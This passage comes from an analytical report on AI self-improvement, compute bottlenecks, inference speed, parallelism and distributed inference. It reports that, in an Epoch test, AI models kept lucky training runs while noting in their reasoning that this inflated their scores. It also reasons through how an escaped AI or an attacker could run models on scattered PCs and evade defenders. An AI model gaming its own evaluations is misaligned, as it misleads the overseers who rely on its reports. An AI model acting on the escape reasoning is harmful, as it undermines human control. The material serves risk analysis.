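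The size of the overhang depends on how wasteful present software is. Researchers usually measure this as software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as needing less training compute to reach the same capability. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that those of 2012 needed for the same results. A more recent example comes from a public competition to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, contestants have set 77 records since May 2024 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. That is a 32-fold gain without extra hardware, but the model is so small that many people could try ideas on it with little computing power, and tricks that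 work on small models don't always work on large ones.

### When software improvement feeds on itself

People made most of these improvements. If AIs made them instead, each gain in efficiency would let them do more research on the same chips, which would lead to further gains. A software-only intelligence explosion is runaway improvement of this kind on a fixed stock of chips. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

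Ord sets out the usual way of modelling this contest. He starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the thing that research improves. In models of AI it usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
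- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that represents the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, the duplication exponent, is between 0 and 1, and allows for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The larger it is, the smaller the percentage gain that the same effort produces as A rises.

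Once AIs do all the research, the amount of labour equals the computing power that runs them, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = CA. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, δ C^λ is constant, and the long-run behaviour depends only on the exponent of A. When λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and every improvement raises the percentage growth rate. When λ is less than β, the rate falls as A rises. When the two are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate.

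The table compares two sets of made-up values. In both, A starts at 1 and grows at 100 per cent a year.

| | λ | β | First doubling of A | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 months | 5 weeks | just under 3 years |
| Fading | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9 months | 5 years | 23 years |

In the explosive case, A reaches infinity after 40 months. In the fading case, A never stops rising, but its growth slows from 100 per cent a year to 25 per cent over ten years. The two cases look much the same for most of the first year.

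C appears in the equation only as part of the constant. Doubling the number of chips would bring the explosion forward from 40 months to 23, but it wouldn't turn the fading case into an explosive one. If the equation is right, a shortage of chips can delay a software-only explosion but not prevent it, which would suggest that a shortage isn't reliable protection.

The equation gives only weak support to premise 2, however, because A measures efficiency. An explosion in A gives the AI's owner a huge number of AI workers who are no cleverer than before, which Ord says is more accurately called a labour explosion. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the AIs could also spend some of their time making themselves more intelligent. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little impact on the world.

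Several researchers have tried to find out whether λ exceeds β, the condition for an explosion, usually by estimating the ratio λ/β. Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, game-playing systems and language models. Their central estimates of the ratio were above 1, but so uncertain that values below 1 were also plausible. They then looked at OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers after 2022, and their figures imply a ratio just under 1.

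Ho and Whitfill don't trust either method. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, and looking at one company leaves out what it learned from others. Jones's equation was also designed for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while in a software explosion the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold. Eth and Davidson, using similar data, concluded that the ratio probably exceeds 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten years.

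### The time each cycle takes

Ord's main objection, which is separate from λ and β, is that the equation assumes every tiny improvement starts to help immediately. In practice, an AI has to think of a change, test it, and train a new model before that model can do any research. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the generation time.

If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of cycles can take place before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity, however large the gains. Suppose that, in the explosive case above, each cycle takes three months, and A rises at the end of it by the amount the equation predicts from A's value at the start. After 13 cycles, or 39 months, A has grown about 120-fold. In the smooth version of the equation, A grows more than 200,000-fold in the same 39 months and reaches infinity a month later.

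Ord proved that A reaches infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten so quickly that their total length is finite, and A grows without limit over those cycles. The gains can shrink from one cycle to the next. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined digital researchers making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then six months, and so on, so that an infinite number of doublings take place within four years.

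Ord thinks it very unlikely that real cycles could keep shrinking like this. Rewriting the software tools around a model might take seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. His best guess is that progress would accelerate while AIs took over from people, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

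Ord doesn't find this reassuring. Even without an explosion, if AI made research ten times faster, we would get a decade of progress every year. Premise 2 depends little on whether A becomes infinite, since Sotala's threshold might be a few years of ordinary progress away. Ord also doubts that we could determine in advance, by measurement, which path we are on, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at levels of ability that nobody has reached. He suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times.

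### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Putting L = CA into Jones's equation treats labour as the only input to AI research. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a million automated researchers without the compute to test their ideas might not get far. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added experiments to the model, along with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 0, research needs labour and compute in a fixed ratio, such as a thousand chips for every researcher, and extra researchers without extra chips contribute nothing. The higher σ is, the more easily careful thinking can replace experiments.

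Whitfill and Wu worked out when software-only growth explodes. In Ord's symbols, the conditions are:

- If σ is greater than 1, λ must be greater than β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β, where γ is the share of research output that depends on compute.
- If σ is less than 1, β must be less than 0, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances.

They consider the last condition implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research, which cuts λ by two-thirds. The explosive case in the table would then fade out, because λ would fall from 0.8 to 0.27, well below 0.5. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ/β also drop below 1 under this assumption.

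To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, salaries from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

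With this data, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. They then tried a version of the model in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Chips had become cheaper, but the biggest models had grown so fast that an experiment at that scale had become more expensive, even compared with salaries. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions. The first version therefore allows a software-only explosion and the second all but rules it out, although both use the same data.

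Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute in a different way, which is below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

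Eth and Davidson recognise the bottleneck but think AIs could get round it. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model suggests this may not help. If a new algorithm makes all training more efficient, the company's biggest model benefits too, and the number of experiments the company can run at that scale stays the same. Researchers can avoid this problem if small experiments reliably predict results in large models. But a fixed ability to make these predictions only raises the speed of progress. To escape the bottleneck, the AIs would have to keep getting better at making them.

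In a survey in *Research acceleration* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep their AI coding agents for three months. So AI labour is already worth a good deal of compute to these researchers. But we can't infer σ from this, because research could still depend on experiments once AI labour had grown a thousandfold.

### Data, and compute as a ceiling

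Sebastian Benthall made a more general case that an AI can't get far by rewriting itself. He treated intelligence as the ability to make good predictions and considered four ways to improve them. An AI can calculate more accurately only until its calculations are perfect, and faster only up to the speed of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve its starting assumptions, because any good reason to change them would have to come from evidence. The fourth way is to get better data, which it has to collect from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data to predict better, and that these might become harder to get over time.

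The argument shows that limits exist but not how far away they are. An AI that runs at a thousandth of the speed its hardware allows can improve a lot before it needs another chip, and the 32-fold gain in the GPT-2 competition suggests that software can be that wasteful. Benthall's third point is also too strict. Engineers often choose between neural network designs by testing them on existing data, and an AI could do the same. His point about data is harder to answer. "That Alien Message" suggests that a superintelligence could learn a lot from a little data, but only with a lot of computation, so an AI that is short of both can't use one to make up for the other. Benthall said his argument wasn't decisive, and thought it should turn attention to who controls data.

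In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares self-improving AI to a chain reaction, as Yudkowsky does. His reproduction number is the boost that better AI gives to further research, divided by the rate at which research is getting harder. If the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. In the basic model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing this number, so a company with few chips can exceed 1 even if a company with many does not. Burtsev adds that a process that has just passed 1 looks like ordinary progress at first.

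In Burtsev's model, developers may have the software for a more capable AI but can't use it until they have enough chips to run it. He assumed that a superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as a human-level AI, and that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. In one scenario, software progress alone would take about 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Compute causes no delay if the world starts with eight times what a human-level AI needs, but if it starts with only twice as much, the transition takes about 16 years.

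Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, and some are far from current trends. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI measured, a hundredfold increase would take less than five years. But the ceiling would still matter if software improved very quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in about five months, and compute would grow by only about half in that time even at Epoch's rate. So developers would need about 65 times the compute of a human-level AI at the start. Whether the ceiling stops them depends on the size of the hardware overhang at that point and on whether a superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of a human-level AI, which nobody knows.

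### What AI researchers have managed so far

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether current models can do the kind of research that these equations assume (David Owen and Lynette Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to improve a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, or one chip running for about four months, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen this method.

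Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of its improvement, or 35 per cent ignoring how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept those that scored well by chance, while noting in their internal reasoning that this would inflate their scores. A person had to check everything they reported, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

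Owen and Bye also tested newer models, which had probably seen the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of that method, but still fell short of the original. This suggests that the models have trouble carrying out research ideas, not only thinking of them.

This is one task in one area of AI research, and two companies' models can't represent everything AI will be able to do in a year. AIs do better when the goal is precise and they can check their progress quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* credits Claude Fable 5 with a new record for the fastest training of a small image-recognition program to 94 per cent accuracy on a single chip. Over two days, another AI agent tried about 700 changes to the code for training a small language model and found about 20 that helped, for a total gain of 11 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol has also carried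 out the final stage of training for a smaller model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cautions that examples like these are hard to generalise from, because people are more likely to report successes.

These successes bear on the dispute over σ. An AI can make hundreds of attempts at a small, quick task on very few chips, so labour easily replaces compute. Researchers can't work that way on the largest models, because each attempt uses so much compute. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, warns that even if AIs overcome their lack of creativity and judgement, progress might slow because of limits on compute, the need for data from real-world experiments, or obstacles that nobody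 has recognised yet because they aren't holding anything back today.

The models are improving quickly. OpenAI estimated that, of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, its agents could complete 23 per cent in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work. METR notes that the most direct evidence of acceleration, faster gains in what new models can do, appears only after those models exist.

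## What parallel computation can and cannot speed up

According to premise 3, many machines working in parallel can make up for one that is too slow or too small. That is true of only some kinds of parallel work, and "parallel" can describe at least three different arrangements.

Some parallel computation happens inside a single chip. An H100 has the equivalent of more than half a million circuits that multiply numbers at the same time. They suit neural networks because each layer of a network takes billions of multiplications that don't depend on one another.

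Engineers can also split one model across several chips, because it doesn't fit in one chip's memory or because they want it to run faster. Each chip then holds part of the model, and the chips have to exchange partial results for every token. How well this works depends mostly on the links between the chips.

The simplest arrangement is to run many independent copies of the model. Each copy works on its own text, so the copies can be in different buildings or countries. Adding copies raises total output but does not make any copy finish its text sooner.

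If a model doesn't fit on one machine, its owner has to split it across several, which requires fast connections between them. If the model fits but runs too slowly, running more copies on other machines helps only when the task can be divided into parts that can be done at the same time.

### The brain's hundred steps

The brain is the usual example of a powerful computer made of slow parts. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, yet a person can recognise a face or understand a spoken sentence in about half a second. If each step takes a neuron around five milliseconds, that leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Jerry Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps" in intelligent activity the most obvious limit on any theory of how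 thinking works.

The brain makes up for this by doing many operations in each step. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, half a second of thought takes 5 × 10^14 operations, or about 5 trillion in each of the hundred steps.

This is good evidence that quick judgements need very little serial speed, but it is weaker evidence about slow thinking. A mathematician who works on a proof for an hour has time for around 700,000 steps, and many of them depend on earlier ones. Nobody has shown that more neurons could make up for having less time.

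The brain's neurons are also packed together and densely wired. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an older estimate from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found that the brain sends 18 to 640 trillion signals a second across its connections. The fastest supercomputer on a comparable test in 2014 reached 23 trillion. AI Impacts pointed out that as a computer grows, the number of connections it needs for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors. The brain is therefore evidence for premise 3 when processors are very well connected, but it is little evidence about computers scattered across the internet.

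### Ten thousand times faster than a person

Transistors, by contrast, are fast enough to carry out very long chains of steps. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue from this speed that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They make this argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

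A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, so the transistor is at least ten million times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a neuron's pulse is so complicated that reproducing one takes 1,000 transistor switches in a row. A machine would then still be 10,000 times faster than a brain, and would get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

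Yudkowsky and Soares count only the transistor switches that must happen in sequence, and set no limit on how many transistors work side by side. Their figure of 1,000 switches covers passing a pulse along, not the process that determines whether the neuron fires. They don't know how many transistors that process would take, but would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switches in series, because biology tends to work in parallel. They are describing what physics permits, not predicting how fast any particular AI will run.

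Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had already criticised comparisons of this kind in a 2024 post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second, but it does nothing useful in a single tick. The Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to do even the smallest matrix multiplication. Using the chip efficiently requires larger multiplications that take around 100 microseconds.

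A typical large language model of the time had about 100 layers, with at least two such multiplications in each, and every layer needs the result of the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds. The model does all of them for every token, and it can't start a token until it has finished the previous one. Erdil concluded that it could write at most about 50 tokens a second.

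Engineers have since passed that limit. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. That is 14 times the standard speed, which would therefore be about 54 tokens a second.

Even this is a poor measure of thinking speed, because a model may write a lot to reach a conclusion that a person reaches quickly. As noted earlier, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. If Sol needs about as many, it would write them in 2 to 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second, 3 to 27 times faster than the person. At the standard speed it would take half an hour to five hours. These times exclude running tests and waiting for other programs.

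So the fastest leading model is perhaps ten times faster than a person at this sort of work, far less than 10,000 times. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because Erdil was describing existing software on general-purpose chips and they were describing the best machine that someone could build. Custom hardware is much faster. Simon Willison, a programmer who publishes notes on model speeds, reported in February 2026 that a start-up called Taalas had built a version of Llama 3.1 8B directly into hardware and was running it at 17,000 tokens a second. That is about 300 times the standard speed of Sol, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and hardware with one model built into it can't switch to a better one.

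*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, lists ways to speed up a language model further. A developer could shorten the model's reasoning, merge its layers, run several attempts at once and keep the best, and use special chips at higher clock speeds with aggressive cooling. Branwen would not be surprised if such changes cut the time to generate a program from 1.5 seconds to something like 10 milliseconds. He hasn't built any of this, and some of the changes might make the model worse.

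Building such a machine would also take a lot of hardware. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with an estimate for a 175-billion-parameter model that has a separate multiplying circuit for every parameter, roughly as the brain has a synapse for every connection. The engineer estimated that it might run about a million times faster than the brain but would need around 310,000 times the chip area of an H100. Erdil doubted the speed. He calculated that a single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and that light would take so long to cross it that the chip couldn't run at more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that a designer would use thousands of separate chips with optical links, and the two didn't agree.

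For premise 3, the exact speed matters less than the hardware needed to reach it. A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a person needs an enormous amount of specialised hardware, so it can't run on a rack of ordinary servers. The engineer concluded that an AI that escaped onto ordinary computers would be hopelessly slow next to AIs that defenders ran on special hardware. Another commenter objected that a clever enough AI might find software that uses old chips well, and that defenders may not have an AI they trust.

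### Amdahl's law

For tasks that people or AIs can divide, the limit on parallel work comes from a rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose a job takes one hour on one machine. A share p of it can be divided among machines, and the rest, 1 − p, has to happen in order. With N machines, the divisible part takes p/N of an hour. The rest still takes 1 − p, because extra machines can't help with it. The whole job now takes (1 − p) + p/N hours, so the speed-up is

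S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As N grows, p/N approaches zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). The table shows how many times faster the job gets.

| Share that divides (p) | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A job that takes 100 hours on one machine takes 20.8 hours on 100 machines if 80 per cent of it can run in parallel. Adding another 900 machines saves 43 minutes. If 99 per cent can run in parallel, the same 900 machines cut the time from about two hours to a little over one.

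The formula ignores the work of coordination. AI agents that share a job have to tell each other what they have found, merge their results and sort out conflicts when two of them change the same file. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, add an efficiency factor E, between 0 and 1, for these losses:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/(N × E))

Lin and colleagues give the example of a code review in which 80 per cent of the work can be divided among agents, with an efficiency of 0.8 to account for coordination losses. Two agents are 1.43 times as fast as one, four are 2.22 times as fast, eight 3.08 and sixteen 3.81. Without coordination losses, sixteen agents would be 4 times as fast. They call the formula behind these figures a back-of-envelope aid and say that nobody has validated it as a law.

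It probably overstates the speed-up from large teams, because E stays the same however many agents there are. A fixed loss of 20 per cent barely reduces the speed-up from a thousand agents and doesn't change the maximum. In practice, coordination usually gets harder as a team grows. Suppose each extra agent adds 1 per cent to the overhead, so that N agents do the work of N/(1 + 0.01(N − 1)). A thousand agents then do the work of 91, and the speed-up on a 99 per cent parallel job falls from 91-fold to 48-fold. The next section compares teams of real AI agents with one better model.

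Amdahl's law describes how much sooner more machines can finish a fixed job. People who get more machines often take on a bigger job, and the part that has to happen in order may hardly grow. Someone who searches a thousand programs for a known type of flaw has to describe the flaw only once, however many machines they use. Premise 3 is best supported for this kind of work.

At the other extreme, each token in a single chain of reasoning depends on the tokens before it, so a hundred copies can't write one argument a hundred times faster. Agents have the same problem on a larger scale. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) describes how an agent plans, acts, checks its work and tries again, with each call to the model waiting for the previous one, so the delays add up.

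Better algorithms can reduce the need to generate tokens one at a time, though. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and carries on. The output has exactly the same statistics as if the large model had written everything itself. Diffusion models go further by starting with a block of blanks and filling it in over several rounds, many tokens at a time. Mercury 2, a diffusion model, was the fastest in a July 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, at 939 tokens a second, but it was not among the most capable models in that comparison. The serial share in Amdahl's formula therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and an AI that is good at designing algorithms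 could reduce it.

### Many slow copies or one fast one

A set of chips can either run many copies of an AI model at moderate speed or run a few as fast as possible. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes how this tradeoff depends on the hardware.

A single H100 chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. This takes 21 milliseconds at 3.3 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for one copy takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's multiplying circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Engineers get round this memory bottleneck, which Cannell described, by batching, or letting many copies use each reading of the parameters. By Erdil's formula, about 300 copies can share each reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the memory. Each copy still writes 47 tokens a second,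 and the chip as a whole writes 14,000.

The simple formula leaves out the memory each copy needs for its own text, so real batches on one chip are smaller. Erdil's fuller model includes both price and speed, and with a heavy weight on speed, the best setup for this 70-billion-parameter model is a group of seven H100s running 136 copies at once.

To make one copy faster, an engineer spreads the model over more chips, so each chip has less to read. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer. Each exchange takes several microseconds, and longer with more chips. Past a certain number of chips, the extra delay exceeds the time saved on reading, so adding more makes the model slower. Erdil estimated that the 70-billion-parameter model reaches its top speed of 189 tokens a second on 24 H100s, and that GPT-4 reaches 106 tokens a second on 460. Both estimates include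 speculative decoding.

On this model, a company with a million H100s can't make one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model run any faster than someone with 24 can. Better chips raise this top speed slowly. Erdil estimated that it rose by about 45 per cent between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and the H100 of 2022, far less than the chips' arithmetic speed did.

The faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic launched in February 2026 ran 2.5 times as fast as the standard version and cost six times as much per token, according to Willison. OpenAI's Ultrafast service uses hardware from Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a dinner plate. The Cerebras chip Willison described in 2024 is 57 times as large as an H100 and keeps 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so data travels a much shorter distance.

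The gap between one copy's speed and total output is just as large on Nvidia's own equipment. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single agent running that model reached 848 tokens a second in November 2026 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, up from 596 about a month earlier. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of data-centre speeds, lists more than a million tokens a second for the same type of rack running many copies of gpt-oss 120B. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the rack's combined output is over a thousand times the single agent's speed.

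### Whether scattered machines can replace a data centre

All of this assumes fast links between chips. An AI without a data centre, or a group that wanted to avoid attention, might have to use many ordinary computers in different places. If the model is too big for any one of them, it has to run across several, and the internet adds a delay every time one machine passes its results to the next.

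Suppose ten machines each hold a tenth of a model's layers, and a message between machines takes 50 milliseconds. To produce a token, each machine in turn runs its layers and sends the result to the next, and the tenth sends the new token back to the first. These ten messages take half a second, so the model can't write more than two tokens a second even if the chips are infinitely fast. At that speed, a task of 100,000 tokens takes 14 hours and a task of a million takes almost six days. In a data centre, where a message takes around 10 microseconds, the ten messages take a tenth of a millisecond.

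The problem is delay rather than the amount of data. For a model the size of GPT-3, each message is about 24 kilobytes, which a home connection can send in a few hundredths of a second or less. The delay depends heavily on how the model is split. If the machines divided up every layer, as chips in a data centre do, they would have to exchange results about four times per layer. With 80 layers and 50 milliseconds per exchange, one token would take at least 16 seconds.

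Slow links limit the speed of each copy much more than the total output. If each of the ten machines needs 5 milliseconds of computing per token, it spends 99 per cent of the time waiting, and could work on about a hundred other copies in the meantime. If the machines had enough memory for all the copies' texts, the copies would together write around 200 tokens a second, though each would still write fewer than two.

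#### Running a split model over the internet

The best-known system that works this way is Petals, which volunteers run on their own graphics cards. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes using Petals to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, on machines spread over two continents. Volunteers' computers can disconnect at any moment, so the user's machine keeps a record of what it has sent to each one. If one disconnects, the user's machine sends that record to a replacement, which continues from where the first one stopped.

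Someone with a single graphics card can run a model of this size by keeping it in ordinary memory or on disk and loading it onto the card piece by piece, but this takes at least 11 seconds per token. Petals generated text up to ten times faster. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Petals managed about one step a second. That was an achievement for volunteers' hardware, but it is about a fiftieth of the standard speed of a commercial model today.

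Cunningham's own system splits a model between a graphics card at home and a rented one in a data centre. Each round trip between them takes about 80 milliseconds. The system ran a 7-billion-parameter model at about 9 tokens a second and a 12-billion-parameter model at about 8. The larger model was barely slower because network delay took up most of the time. Cunningham also had the system guess upcoming tokens so that one round trip could deliver several, but the average was only 1.2 to 1.3.

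The quality of the connection mattered more than distance. Cunningham rented the same type of card in Texas from two companies. One sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round trip to 200 to 400 milliseconds, and the system wrote 1.2 tokens a second. The other connected directly, and the system wrote 11 to 17 tokens a second.

A test of a Petals-type system seems to show the opposite. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sending one token's data for BLOOM between two groups of machines took about 0.12 seconds, a small fraction of the total time. The two results are consistent if the machines in that test were slow, because the computing would then take much longer than the network delay. Once the machines are fast enough, the network takes up most of the time, and by Amdahl's law further improvements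 to the chips gain very little.

#### Training over the internet

Delay slows training less than it slows writing. When a model trains on a text of 1,000 tokens, it processes them all together, because the whole text already exists. In the example with ten machines, one pass forward and one pass back through the layers take about a second of delay, while writing the same 1,000 tokens takes more than eight minutes. Borzunov and colleagues found, to their surprise, that adjusting an existing model over the internet was easier than running it.

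Training is limited instead by the volume of data that machines must exchange. If several machines each hold a whole copy of the model and learn from different texts, they have to combine what they have learned. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange is 14 gigabytes. Sending that takes about 19 minutes over a 100-megabit home connection and about 0.3 seconds over the network between servers in a data centre. Training runs involve many thousands of exchanges, so scattered machines have to train alone for long stretches between exchanges or compress what they send.

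The clearest successes are in games. Volunteers have improved the Go program Leela Zero and the chess program Stockfish by having their home computers play huge numbers of games. The computers barely need to communicate, because each can play a game alone and send in the result. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, another of Branwen's essays, considers what would happen if training language models came to work like this, with most of the computing spent on searching for good answers. Developers could then train across many data centres, or in principle across the whole consumer internet, and small competitors could pool their chips.

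Branwen also considers the opposite change, in which someone might find a training method that learns much more from each step but has to take millions of steps in strict order. A few dozen chips, or perhaps a hundred, could then do all the useful work, and the rest of a giant data centre would be idle. A company whose chips were 50 times faster at each step could finish in half a year what would take its rivals 25 years. He gave this scenario less than a 25 per cent chance. A small installation could then train the best model, but it would need very unusual chips, and a million home computers would not help.

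#### Small models that fit on one machine

A group with scattered computers can avoid the network problem by running a complete model on each one, provided the model is small enough to fit. The speed depends heavily on the computers. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) describes tests of a model with 27 billion parameters on two ordinary PCs. Their graphics cards had too little memory for the model, so it ran on the main processor. A desktop from 2022 took 18 seconds to produce the first token and generated 2.36 tokens a second. A laptop from 2018 took 85 seconds and generated 0.62 tokens a second. A model with 2 billion parameters ran at 19.4 tokens a second on the desktop.

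One of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre chips generates about 6,750 tokens a second running DeepSeek R1, according to Nvidia's table. Matching that output would take nearly 2,900 of the 2022 desktops, even with each running the much smaller 27-billion-parameter model. Anyone who took over a network of office PCs would get very little output from it.

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, and an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can read that from its memory about 74 times a second. By Erdil's formula, the card could serve around 20 copies at once before its arithmetic speed became the limit, for a total of nearly 1,500 tokens a second. Real systems fall well short of these figures, and 20 copies would leave each only half a gigabyte for its text. Even so, a few dozen gaming PCs might produce as many tokens a second as a data-centre chip, though from a weaker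 model.

The same PCs would run the trillion-parameter model from earlier in the report slowly. Holding it would take at least 21 RTX 4090s, and with a 50-millisecond delay between machines, each token would take more than a second. A task of 100,000 tokens would take 29 hours, and one of a million would take 12 days. The PCs could work on many such tasks at the same time, which would suit an attacker who had many targets and could wait. An attacker facing defenders who react within a day would do better with the smaller model, unless the task was too hard for it.

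## Many copies in place of one better or faster mind

Past a certain point, extra chips don't make one copy of a model faster, but they let its owner run more copies. Premise 3 therefore depends on what many equally able copies can do that one can't.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. The collective form combines many smaller minds. According to the wiki of EA Forum, a discussion site, his definition requires the group as a whole to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system in many very general fields. A million AIs that together did the work of a large company would not qualify, because large companies already exist.

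Many copies, a better mind and a faster mind each suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* calls the tasks a form suits its "direct reach". A million ordinary copies might eventually invent a far better mind, but an AI trying to do damage quickly has to rely on its direct reach.

One fast mind can usually replace many slower ones. A mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person can do the work of 100 people by taking their jobs one after another, but 100 people can't match it if each step depends on the one before, as Amdahl's law implies. In the reading group's example, someone ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

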